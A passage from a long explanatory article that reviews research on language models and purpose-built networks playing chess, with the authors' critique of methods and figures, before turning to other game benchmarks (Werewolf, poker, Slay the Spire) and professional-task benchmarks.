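| Random legal move | – | 100 | – | 14.8 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 had evidently learned how the pieces move, since it could list one piece's legal moves almost perfectly, yet it chose an illegal move in 17.5% of positions. The model has more to keep track of when it must find a good move anywhere on the board than when it only has to check the piece on a named square. It may also never go back to check the move it chooses.

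The blindfold columns measure state tracking most directly here, because the positions are the same and only the history differs. The share of legal moves fell by more than 45 points for Doubao and by about 38 for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers read the two models' answers, they found that both tried to rebuild the board but struggled, especially after more than 90 turns.

Among the chat models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B made more legal moves blindfold than with the FEN, and GPT-4.1 made about as many. The researchers thought that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B were mostly guessing a continuation from the last move. A plausible continuation is usually legal, but it is less likely to be good, and GPT-4.1's share of top-three moves dropped from 29.3% with the FEN to 20.2% blindfold. So a chat model can make a fairly high share of legal moves without having worked out where the pieces are.

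Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of bad calculation. It identified every piece in the legal-move test but solved only 14% of the puzzles. Its solutions had to be right at every step, which is a harsh standard, but Maia-1100 met it in 74.6% of cases. For o3, 98% of moves were legal and 62% were in the top three. Supplying the legal moves didn't raise its top-three rate, so its remaining problem was choosing between them.

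The 55.6% for o3 isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's scores because the puzzles differ in difficulty. Lichess also publishes its puzzles with their solutions, so some may have been in o3's training data.

### Boards that nobody has seen

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to determine how much of a model's skill is recall, without knowing what was in the training data. They made 500 positions of each of three kinds.

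- **Book positions** occur at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games, which holds more than 2.7 million games. Any large collection of training text probably discusses many of them.
- **Random-play positions** come from ten random legal moves by each side, and none is in the database. They still resemble openings, with most pieces on the board and recognisable pawn structures.
- **Scrambled positions** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The program rejected impossible ones, such as those with a pawn on the last row.

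Each model got a chess position in FEN notation and had to return one move with a short explanation. The researchers scored the move by centipawn loss, the amount by which it worsens the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move the full 1,000.

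They used two baselines. One picked a legal move at random. The other was Leela Chess Zero with two seconds per position.

| Player | Illegal, book | Illegal, random-play | Illegal, scrambled | Loss, book | Loss, random-play | Loss, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
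| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 18 | 54 |

The GPT rows use moves written as start and end squares, and the Gemini and Claude rows use standard notation. The choice of notation affects the results a little. In standard notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of scrambled positions.

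Every model got worse as the boards became less familiar. When the researchers penalized illegal moves, GPT-4o did worse than the random player on all three kinds of board, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning beat the random player only on book positions. When they counted only legal moves, GPT-5 was about four times better than random on book positions, but no GPT model without substantial reasoning beat random play on scrambled ones. That last comparison is a bit uneven, because dropping a model's illegal moves also drops the positions where it made them, while the random player's average covers all 500 positions.

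Models also improved less between generations on less familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, average loss fell by 70% on book positions, 11% on random-play positions and 6% on scrambled ones.

### Is it unfamiliarity or difficulty?

Pleiss and colleagues put most weight on the illegal moves. They argue that a scrambled board may be harder to play well, but the rules are the same on every board, so a player who knows them should slow down rather than start breaking them. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for double checks and made errors less than 1% of the time, even with unfamiliar piece symbols. However, looking for double checks is much simpler than choosing a move, and Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on the scrambled boards.

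The paper's own appendix shows a larger problem with the argument: the side to move is in check in 54% of the scrambled positions, compared with 0.4% of the book positions. Most moves are illegal when the king is in check, so a model that overlooks the check will almost certainly choose an illegal move. In a normal position, a model that doesn't look for checks will usually still choose a legal one. A natural-looking move is therefore more likely to be illegal in the scrambled positions, even though the rules are the same.

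Checks explain nearly all of the trouble GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had on scrambled boards. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scrambled positions with a check and 0.9% of those without. The low rate without checks shows that it has learned the rules in a form that carries over to new boards, though it still sometimes fails to notice a check or to find a legal way out of one. The paper's conclusion holds up better for models without much reasoning. Even with all positions involving a check left out, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on random-play boards to 51.7% on scrambled ones.

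Claude's 72% also overstates its failures. The researchers limited its responses to 1,024 tokens, and on 200 of the 500 scrambled boards it reasoned in prose, despite being told to return only the formatted answer, and ran out of tokens. Excluding those boards lowers the figure to 54.3%, though they were probably harder than average.

Leela's loss was about 14 times higher on scrambled boards than on book positions, similar to the ratio of 16 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela learned by playing itself from the normal starting position, so scrambled boards were unfamiliar to it too, but it also searches and never breaks a rule. Some of the rise in loss must therefore come from the difficulty of the boards, or from how centipawns behave in lopsided positions. Leela still lost much less than GPT-5 on scrambled boards, half a pawn per move compared with more than eight.

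### What extra reasoning buys

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on book positions, using about 3,400 tokens per position; by 85% on random-play positions, using about 11,800; and by 65% on scrambled ones, using about 17,000. Pleiss and colleagues calculated that the improvement per 1,000 tokens averaged 22.5% on book positions, 7.2% on random-play positions and 3.8% on scrambled ones. They concluded that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

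I don't think that follows from the division.

An improvement can't exceed 100%, so the more tokens a position takes, the lower the possible percentage gain per token. Even perfect play on the scrambled boards would have registered as only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below the figure for book positions. Measured in centipawns, the order reverses, with reasoning reducing the loss by about 13 centipawns per 1,000 tokens on book positions and by more than 30 on each of the other kinds. But this measure favors unfamiliar boards, where there was much more loss to remove. It is safer to conclude that reasoning helped a lot on every kind of position, used about five times as many tokens on scrambled boards as on book positions, and still left GPT-5 losing almost three pawns per move on the scrambled boards.

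In one of the study's example positions, White is in check on a scrambled board and should move the king out of check, after which a pawn will promote. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all gave illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 recognised the check and made a legal capture, but it missed a queen check that stops the pawn, so White loses the win.

### A missing board or shallow calculation?

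These failures have two common explanations. One is that language models don't represent the board reliably, so they reason about pieces that aren't there. The other is that they represent it correctly but don't look far enough ahead or consider enough replies.

An illegal move can have several causes, though people often treat it as proof that the model lacks a board. When the prompt contains a FEN, the model has no earlier moves to lose track of, but it may expand the FEN wrongly, as GPT-5 did with the knight on g6. It may also have the right board and overlook a check, or write a move so ambiguously that the software rejects it. Illegal moves in blindfold tests are better evidence of failed state tracking, but even there a legal move may only be a good guess.

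The missing-board explanation fits the chat models well. They made many illegal moves even when given the full position, and the two weak models that received a piece list improved. It also fits reasoning models that have to reconstruct a long game, as DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao had to in the blindfold test.

When reasoning models are given a FEN, most of the evidence points to weak calculation as their problem. o3 and GPT-5 answered nearly all rule questions correctly. On random-play boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in 500 positions but still lost 70 centipawns per move, compared with 18 for Leela. Token limits may explain part of this weakness in some tests. *ChessArena* capped reasoning models at 16,384 tokens, fewer than GPT-5 used on average for a scrambled board.

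The two explanations also overlap more than they seem to, since errors in board tracking can make a model calculate badly even if it scores 97% on rule questions. Suppose a model updates an imagined board correctly after 97% of moves. It will get through a five-move line without an error 86% of the time, but if it compares 20 such lines, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 5%. Many errors won't affect the choice of move, but a single one can, as in the position where GPT-5 sent White's queen through an occupied square.

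Newer models do better, but mostly when they reason. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both released after GPT-5, still made illegal moves on more than half of the scrambled boards at their lowest settings. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely broke the rules in full games, but the lines of play it wrote out often contained mistakes. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a better test that would compare rare positions that could arise in a real game with familiar ones, matched for material and number of legal moves. Matching them for checks as well would show whether unfamiliarity alone still makes a reasoning model break the rules.

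## Networks trained on chess

Chatbots may play chess poorly because of their network design or because of their training data. Nearly all are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers and let each token draw on the ones before it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training transformers only on chess.

### A transformer that grades moves

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million weights on chess moves graded by Stockfish. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds grading each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion grades. This would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

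A grade is the estimated chance of winning after the move. Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, and the researchers converted them with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A level position gets a grade of 50%, a one-pawn lead about 59% and a five-pawn lead about 86%. The researchers split this scale into 128 bands and trained the network to predict the right band for each position and move. In a game, ordinary software lists the legal moves, runs the network once on each, and plays the move with the highest expected grade. The network does not write out the opponent's replies, so any looking ahead must happen within a single pass through its layers.

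The researchers also expanded the digits in the FEN strings so that each square always has the same place in the input. This removes the digits that a model could skip, as GPT-5 did when it misplaced a knight.

| Player | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million weights | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search steps | 2620 | 99.6% |
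| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2713 | 99.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | 66.5% |

Against people, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895, above that of the median grandmaster on Lichess and almost 600 points higher than its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while bots play on, people and bots rarely play each other, and bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

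Memorisation can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network plays without search, except that Stockfish helped it finish some won games. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves scored in the top band, and the network switched between them aimlessly and sometimes failed to win. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish check them and choose one.

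Smaller experiments suggest that strength depends partly on the number of layers and the training target. With the number of weights held constant, a network of 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, one of 4 layers 40.5%, one of 8 layers 79.5% and one of 16 layers 81.3%. The drop at 4 layers is a reason not to read much into any one run. More layers allow more consecutive steps of computation, and some of the calculation probably happens in those steps. A 9-million-weight network that learned to grade every move solved 83.3%, while one that learned only to copy Stockfish's top move solved 65.7%. Much of that difference comes from the amount of data, since each position supplies about thirty grades but only one top move.

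Networks learn less from human games alone. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-weight transformer on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or more, with no engine grades. It reached a rating of 1837 against a Stockfish limited to 2000, and further training on games between players rated at least 2200 raised that to 1890. Badanin used about a hundred times as many games as Ruoss and colleagues, and the resulting player looks much weaker, although these ratings use a different scale from the ones in the table.

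So a transformer can play very good chess, but both of these systems relied on outside software to list the legal moves, and neither can write sentences.

### Planning outside and inside the model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) did without the outside list of moves in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Their model, MAV, has 2.7 billion weights and the same design as Google's Gemini models. It started from random weights and learned only from text records of four games: chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex. The chess portion contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move grades. Stockfish spent at least a second on each position, which adds up to almost a century of processor time.

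Given a position and a move, MAV writes the new position, lists the legal moves there with an estimated chance of winning for each, and names the move to play. The last step also deals with the drifting in won positions, because the researchers trained the model to name the move the engine itself would play.

MAV chose a legal move 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards that would never occur in a normal game, and it updated the position correctly equally often. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves on 12.4% of the scrambled boards in Pleiss and colleagues' study. The two studies used different boards, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, MAV's results are good evidence that a transformer can learn the rules of chess well enough to apply them to unfamiliar boards.

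Without search, MAV has a rating of 2923 on a scale tied to published engine ratings. Ruoss and colleagues' network has a rating of 2926 on the same scale, although its rating against bots on Lichess was 2299.

Schultz and colleagues then added planning in two ways. In external search, a conventional program builds a tree of possible continuations and consults MAV about each new position:

1. MAV lists the legal moves in the current position with their grades. The program turns the grades into a prior, a starting probability for each move, which strongly favours the top five.
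2. The program walks down the tree, choosing a move at every position by the rule below, until it reaches a position that it hasn't examined.
3. MAV writes out that position, its legal moves and their grades. The best grade becomes the value of the position.
4. The program passes this value back up the path and updates the average for each move along it.
5. After a set number of these walks, the program plays the move that it tried most often.

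At step 2 the program picks the move with the highest

average value + c × prior × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits, so promising moves get attention early and then have to justify it with good results. No chess engine takes part in the search. If MAV writes something that the program can't read, the program abandons that branch.

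The rating rose to 2988 with 100 walks per move, which took about 40 seconds, and to 3209 with 2,000 walks, which took about 12 minutes. The Stockfish opponents had two seconds per move. Schultz and colleagues warn that these ratings aren't accurate, because they are based on Stockfish's ratings from blitz games, which MAV would be far too slow to play.

In internal search, MAV does the search itself, without an outside program. The researchers wrote out search trees as text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions, and fine-tuned MAV on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% data of the original kind. The prompt gives the number of moves to consider at each position and how far ahead to look. MAV grades the moves, writes the position after each of the best few, grades the replies there, and carries the results back to the first move, in one continuous output. In one example, it first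 graded a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further at its top three moves and found that only a capture on g6 won. MAV produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better with larger trees.

The improvement was measured in games that Schultz and colleagues stopped once one side was ahead by 12 pawns, because the search trees did not teach the model to win quickly and it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly.

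Reasoning models attempt something similar in ordinary prose, but the lines of play they write often contain mistakes. MAV learned from trees that an engine had evaluated, which may account for much of the difference. Its abilities in each game also depended closely on its training. It could track the board in chess and Connect Four, but it had too little training in tracking Hex, so a conventional program tracked the board in that game.

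### The old model that beat the newer chatbots

In 2023, users noticed that an OpenAI model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better chess than ChatGPT. It was a text-completion model, so it continued whatever text it received instead of holding a conversation. To check the reports, *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. Acher gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the header of a game record, as if Magnus Carlsen were playing Ian Nepomniachtchi for the world championship, and let it continue the moves. It could write only five or six tokens at a time, too few for written reasoning.

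Acher put its strength at about 1750, close to the 1755 that Ruoss and colleagues found against bots. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat models of the time, were much less reliable.

Acher's figure for illegal moves, 16% of the games against Stockfish, makes the model look worse than it was. In 53 of the 70 games counted, the illegal "move" was 1-0, the code for a win by White, or the beginning of it. The model was playing Black in nearly all of these games, and White really was winning in most of them. Acher interpreted this as something between an accident and a resignation. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its header already gave the result as 1-0. In six more games the model promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, perhaps because it had run out of tokens, and in five it began a written comment. The model chose an ordinary illegal move in the remaining six games, 1.4%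 of the 439 played.

One proposed explanation is that the model's training text contained a great many game records. Badanin's network learned from human games alone and reached a rating of 1837. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites ChessLLM, a language model that reached 1788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games. These ratings use different scales, but they suggest that plenty of game records could produce a player of roughly the model's strength without any reasoning. The model hadn't just memorised openings, because Acher found that it could play legally to the end of games that began strangely. However, game records don't explain why GPT-4, which was newer and better at most other things, played worse, unless it was trained on far fewer of them.

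Acher's experiment can't establish his explanation that training a model for conversation damages its chess. The chat models differed from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in more than their chat training. He also prompted them differently, sending moves as chat messages, because they answered the game-record prompt with explanations. The completion format isn't enough on its own to produce good chess, since the older text-davinci-003 was also a completion model and made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, which lasted 12 moves on average. A fair test would give the same prompt to two copies of one model, only one of which had received chat training.

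The prompt affects how well some models play. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played worse when Acher directly instructed it to play a game. But changing the header did not improve text-davinci-003's play, so the right format can only bring out a skill that the model already has. Most likely, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from many game records, and a prompt that resembled one let it use what it had learned. Chat training may have made that skill harder to bring out without erasing it. Reasoning models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro have since played well by a different method.

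### Looking for a board inside the network

A model that continues a game record might represent where the pieces are, or it might have learned only which moves tend to follow others. To find out, researchers run a trained network on many games, record the numbers that its layers produce, and train a much smaller model, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new games, the numbers contain information about where the pieces are.

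The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. It was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but probes could recover the state of the squares from its internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a slightly different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Adam Karvonen found a similar internal board in Chess-GPT, a transformer trained on the raw text of chess games.

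In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's network without its search program. In selected tactical positions, they found that the network held information about its own later move in the expected line, and that interfering with this information changed its choice of first move. Bhaskar and colleagues drew on this work to build QUEEN, which connects Leela's network to a language model.

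People often overestimate what a successful probe proves. The moves of a game determine the position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board for itself from a record of the moves. Using a simple probe reduces this risk, as does comparing the result with one from an untrained network. Even if the network does represent the board, it may not use that representation to choose a move, so the experiments that alter the representation are stronger evidence than those that only read it.

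Accuracy per square can also mislead. A probe that gets each square right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 64 right on only about 53% of boards.

None of these results transfers directly to a chatbot. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT were trained only on games, whereas chess is presumably a tiny part of a chatbot's training text. Leela receives the board directly, so its look-ahead isn't evidence that a network can reconstruct a board from a list of moves. And a network that looks ahead along one forcing line in a tactical position may not compare many lines the way a search program does. Probing does show, however, that a network trained to predict moves can form an internal board.

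### Teaching chess to a general model

Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to improve the chess of models that already handled language. They trained three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) on 19,200 position-and-move pairs from Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position in FEN and listed the legal moves.

Their method, called GRPO, has the model write eight answers to the same position. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. The researchers tried two rewards. One gave a point for the exact puzzle solution and nothing for any other move. The other used Ruoss and colleagues' network to grade the chosen move by its chance of winning, so a decent second choice still got partial credit.

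The all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models, probably because a weak player's eight answers are often all wrong, which leaves the method with nothing to compare. Graded rewards worked better, and they also beat supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the right moves. But every model levelled off at around 25% to 30% of the test puzzles. Hwang and colleagues cite a score of 66.5% for players rated 1800, but in Ruoss and colleagues' results that score belongs to a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

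The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on about 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning before the reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller analyses, but the 7-billion-weight Qwen reached a similar plateau and Llama got worse.

To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues tested the original models on two simpler tasks. None ever produced the correct final position when given a starting position and one to five moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions chose the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Without the list of legal moves, reinforcement learning taught the models nothing useful. Writing moves in standard notation also worked much better than giving start and end squares, possibly because standard notation is more common in the models' original training text.

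Hwang and colleagues' results support the claim that a short run of reinforcement learning couldn't make up for these models' missing chess knowledge, but not their broader conclusion that reinforcement learning can't do so at all. Each run made one pass through the data, so the model received grades on about 154,000 answers, while Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from 100,000 times as many. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program, acquired its knowledge from reinforcement learning alone, but it played 44 million games against itself. The plateau also may not apply to a stronger starting model, since GPT-5 with reasoning did well on a similar board-updating task in *ChessQA*.

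*ChessArena* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to give it more chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. The training data were written discussions of chess, followed by selected games from the paper's own competition. The model was then trained using GRPO with rewards from Stockfish.

| Measure | Original Qwen3-8B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
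|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Top-three move, legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Top-three move, no list | 2.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |
| Legal move, no list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Precision when listing one piece's moves | 14.1% | 51.9% | 52.6% |

On this scale, a player moving at random is rated 1524 and Maia-1100 is rated 2220. The original model was worse than random, while the trained model was clearly better than random but still far below Maia-1100. The trained model's rating comes from only 16 games and has an interval of 1593 to 1959, so it is uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributed to it. The separate test on 1,000 positions is firmer evidence. In that test, reinforcement learning raised the share of top-three moves by 17 percentage points when the model had the list.

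The model learned most of what it knows about the rules from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning hardly changed its ability to list one piece's legal moves, and about half its answers were still wrong, but the moves it chose for itself were legal much more often. The model may have learned to pick moves that are usually safe without learning exactly which moves the rules allow. With 87.6% of its moves legal, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in about one game in 200, so it still depends on being given the list of legal moves. The researchers suspect that it relies on memorisation.

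### The price, and the effect on other skills

A transformer can learn to play chess at or near grandmaster level from billions of engine-graded moves. Such data is unusually easy to produce for chess because Stockfish is free and grades any position in a fraction of a second. Improving a general model takes much less computing but achieves much less. One of Hwang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took about 14 hours on four A100 graphics processors, and a supervised run took about one hour.

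The effect on general ability is harder to determine, because the strongest networks had no general ability before they were trained on games. Ruoss and colleagues, Schultz and colleagues, and Badanin all trained theirs from scratch. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to combining game training with general training in a larger model, but they didn't try it.

Reports on general models conflict. Hwang and colleagues caution that training heavily on FEN strings, as in ChessLLM, can reduce a model's ordinary answers to fragments of notation. Some of their own models also deteriorated. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Llama's analysis of one position became strings of unrelated words, such as "lucky matched me bite pull". The researchers didn't test whether the models' other skills had suffered.

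*ChessArena* reports the opposite for its trained Qwen3-8B, which improved on tests of programming, competition mathematics and logic puzzles and held roughly steady on others. The result is encouraging, but the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. The paper also describes adding "a portion of chess data" during reinforcement learning, which implies that some of the training material wasn't chess and could have produced some of the gains. Isolating the effect of chess would require a comparison with a model given the same training without the chess data.

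QUEEN sidesteps part of the problem by connecting a language model to a separate chess network, and it reached a rating of 2697.

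## Other games and specialised work

Epoch AI, which runs the chess-puzzle benchmark, thinks chess has little broader significance. It keeps the test because the puzzles plausibly draw on planning and spatial reasoning, and it treats them as a light version of more complex video-game benchmarks. If the puzzles do draw on these skills, models that play chess well should also do well at other games that need planning, and perhaps at long professional tasks.

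### Hidden cards and hidden roles

In February 2026, Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to the platform that runs its chess tournaments. Unlike chess, where both players can see the whole board, these games involve hidden information. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes both.

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, have to identify them by talking and voting. The game is played entirely in ordinary language, and models play on both sides, so the benchmark covers lying as well as detecting lies. Kelly's example of good play is a model that notices when a player's votes contradict their public claims. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the ranking of 22 January 2026, which predates most of the models discussed below. They also led Kaggle's chess leaderboard.

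The poker benchmark uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form in which a player can bet all their chips on any turn. A model has to estimate its chance of winning without seeing the opponent's cards, then decide whether that chance justifies the cost of calling. If the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 50, the model must put in 50 to compete for a final pot of 200, so calling is profitable only if it wins more than 25% of the time. The right estimate depends on how often this opponent bluffs.

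Luck makes poker results slow to settle. If a player's average profit is *e* per hand and the results of single hands have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of hands needed before a 95% margin shrinks to the size of the profit is about

hands = (1.96 × s / e)²

Detecting an edge of 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a standard deviation of 10, takes about 38,000 hands, so a short televised final can't reliably rank two similar models. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put the two Gemini models first in all of Kaggle's rankings, but it described the standings before the final poker leaderboard, due on 4 February, so it isn't good evidence about poker.

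In team and head-to-head games, a model's result also depends on the other players. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark built on a range of video games, the small open model Minitron-8b won none of its single-player games but had the second-highest Elo rating when models played each other. *Orak* cautions that this comes from only one evaluation episode, so some of the difference may be chance. Werewolf ratings could shift in the same way when different models take part. Google also owns Game Arena and makes the models that lead it, although Kelly calls the platform independent.

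### From barely winning to 98%

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game. The player climbs through three acts of fights while adding cards to a deck, and one lost fight ends the run. A deck that wins early fights is often wrong for the final bosses, and the player cannot see the order in which cards will be drawn.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark for the game, in October 2026. The model has to read the screen, click on the right things and keep going without help or a special feed of the game's state. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months frontier models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17% and the other models won almost nothing, while the best human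 players win an estimated 85%.

A run involves so many fights that small differences in reliability become large differences in win rate. If a run contained 25 equally dangerous fights and the player survived each with probability *q*, the chance of winning would be *q*²⁵. Astra's 17% win rate would then correspond to losing about one fight in 14, and the best humans' 85% to losing about one in 150. At the easiest setting, Astra would lose about one in 1,200. Real fights aren't equally dangerous. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing network that made 7% of its decisions in the last act's boss fight and suffered 59% of its losses there.

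The original game came out nearly a decade ago, and models' training text presumably includes a great deal about it, so Ou and Chen also tested the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, which launched in March 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, and top humans win about 95% of runs on it, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better. The result does suggest that Astra's skill isn't just recall of guides to the original. But the sequel is only partly unfamiliar, because it keeps some of the original's characters and sold three million copies in its first week. Astra was released in September, so its training text may also include some discussion of the sequel.

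Progress on the sequel was also quick. Earlier in 2026, as The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reported, five set-ups using frontier models failed to win a single game at its easiest level, where human players win 16% of the time by the developers' count. The two results don't measure the same thing, because those set-ups received the game as text and SpireClimb uses the screen, but using the screen is hardly easier.

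Very long games also test whether a model recovers after a disaster, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, ran Astra in the building game Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that Astra got further than any earlier AI system before an explosion destroyed its stored equipment, and that it then spent several hours growing potatoes. This single run doesn't show whether the model had lost track of its goal or had no workable plan for rebuilding.

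### Networks that play only this game

Chen and colleagues trained networks on Slay the Spire 2 alone, one for each of six characters. At the hardest setting, the networks won 62% to 77% of runs without searching ahead. Of the runs that human players of all levels uploaded to a community site, 11% to 20% were wins. Astra's 35% is therefore well above the ordinary player's win rate at that setting and about half the specialised networks' rate.

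The comparison is uneven because the networks received exact records of every card and enemy, plus calculated consequences such as the damage a card would do, instead of having to read a screen. When Chen and colleagues removed the identities of cards, relics and enemies, the network for one character won no runs. Removing the calculated consequences lowered its win rate by 8.3 percentage points. The versions of the game also differed.

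Each character's network was trained on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions. A full run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, so this is equivalent to roughly 1.6 to 8.4 million runs. An anonymous programmer, 8e9f, built a similar specialist for the original game at home. *Amber Eye* reports that the program won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty after a month of training on a desktop computer. It played about 13.8 million practice games in that month, which would take a person almost 1,600 years at an hour a game.

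Winning even one game can take more than one skill. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compared a trained network with Spire Mentor, a program that searches ahead during fights. With one character at the hardest setting, Spire Mentor won 18 of 400 games and the network won 55. When Spire Mentor fought with decks that the network had built, it won 70. The program was therefore better at fighting and the network was better at choosing cards, which their separate win rates alone would not have shown.

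### Tax returns, spreadsheets and office tasks

The material in professional benchmarks is much less familiar than the material in games, and models' 2026 scores on these benchmarks are often low. Most of the published scores come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes a tax test with 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files. The model has to search a client's records, find issues the client may have missed and prepare the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, and three models passed none. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when tests reveal gaps in models' skills.

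A pass requires 95% of the marks on a grading list, which explains much of why the scores are low. Suppose the list has 40 items and a model gets each one right 88% of the time, independently. It passes only if it misses two or fewer, which happens about 13% of the time. At 95% per item, it would pass 68% of the time. A model can therefore score near 10% even if most of its work is correct, though the errors might still matter a lot to a tax client.

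In a more independent test, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and short research reports. Each model got one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, but Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met the organisation's standards. The models were best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The judges had no product to sell, but they were assessing possible replacements for themselves, and 11 tasks is a small sample.

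The software around the model matters here too. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* page lists a best score of 15.8% for Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra scored 7.9% in ChatGPT. These scores correspond to 16 and 8 tasks, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Snorkel, another vendor, also helped fund Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark co-led by the RDI centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The benchmark has 122 tasks across 55 sub-industries, or only about two each. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2% and Astra second with 34.2%. The usual margin of error with 122 tasks is about nine points, so their order is uncertain.

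### What it means when scores rise together

Researchers often treat correlation between benchmarks as evidence of general ability. If the models that do well at mathematics also do well at chess and tax work, one underlying ability might explain why.

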